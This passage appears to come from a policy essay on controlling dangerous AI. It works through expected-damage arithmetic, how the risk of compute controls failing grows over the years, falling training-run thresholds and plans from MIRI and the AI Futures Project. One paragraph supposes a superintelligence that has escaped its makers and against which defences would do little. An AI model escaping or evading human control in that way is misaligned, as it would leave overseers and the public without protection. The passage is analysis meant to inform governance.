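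People who expect only limited harm from small states' AI have a reason to tolerate some failures. If each attempt is stopped with probability *q*, each success would do harm *L*, and defences prevent a share *r* of that harm, the expected damage from *n* attempts is *n*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*L*. Raising *q* from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the damage by nine-tenths, and so do defences that prevent nine-tenths of the harm. A government can choose whichever is cheaper, or do some of both. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends investing in resilience to AI and wants intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring compute.

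This reasoning works well for drones and for most hacking. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts have been costly but have not threatened other countries' survival. It works less well for biological weapons. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and a designed pathogen could be worse. The standard for models that help with such weapons should therefore be much stricter than the nuclear one, but it need not be perfection, because defences can still reduce the toll.

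For a superintelligence that has escaped its makers, *r* might be close to zero, in which case better defences could not replace stopping every attempt. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful, as James Fearon does, can accept a lower standard.

### How long the controls would have to last

A small risk adds up if the controls have to work for a long time. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each year, they have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty. But the risk would probably rise as training became cheaper. If it started at 1 per cent and grew by half each year, the chance of avoiding failure would be 87 per cent after five years and 27 per cent after ten.

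Governments can respond by lowering the permitted size of training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts lower it regularly. Each reduction would keep the rule in line with what small runs can achieve, but inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known sites or new chips does.

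Slowing research would postpone that failure, but that would take more than chip controls. The MIRI post cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Governments would also have to watch researchers, including those outside the agreement. A December 2025 blog post from MIRI raises the possibility that efficiency improves as much as 60-fold a year for those catching up. At that rate, a run that takes 8,000 chip-years today would take about two chip-years after two years, and chip controls would not stay effective for long.

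These numbers are a serious problem for MIRI's plan, since MIRI thinks solving alignment could take decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to finish sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries that do not trust each other cannot make deals once dangerous AI can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware. The plan therefore has the leading powers spend about a decade developing AI they can trust, which might then protect everyone against unsafe systems built by others. The plan would have to prevent almost all failures, but only until about 2040.

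There is no such end date for models that help to make pathogens. The number of states able to train one would keep growing, and trustworthy AI in the United States or China would not by itself protect people from a pathogen. Controls could still give governments a few years to strengthen their defences, for instance by improving ventilation in public buildings. Those defences would reduce the harm from a later failure, even if the pathogen came from a state that nobody had been watching.
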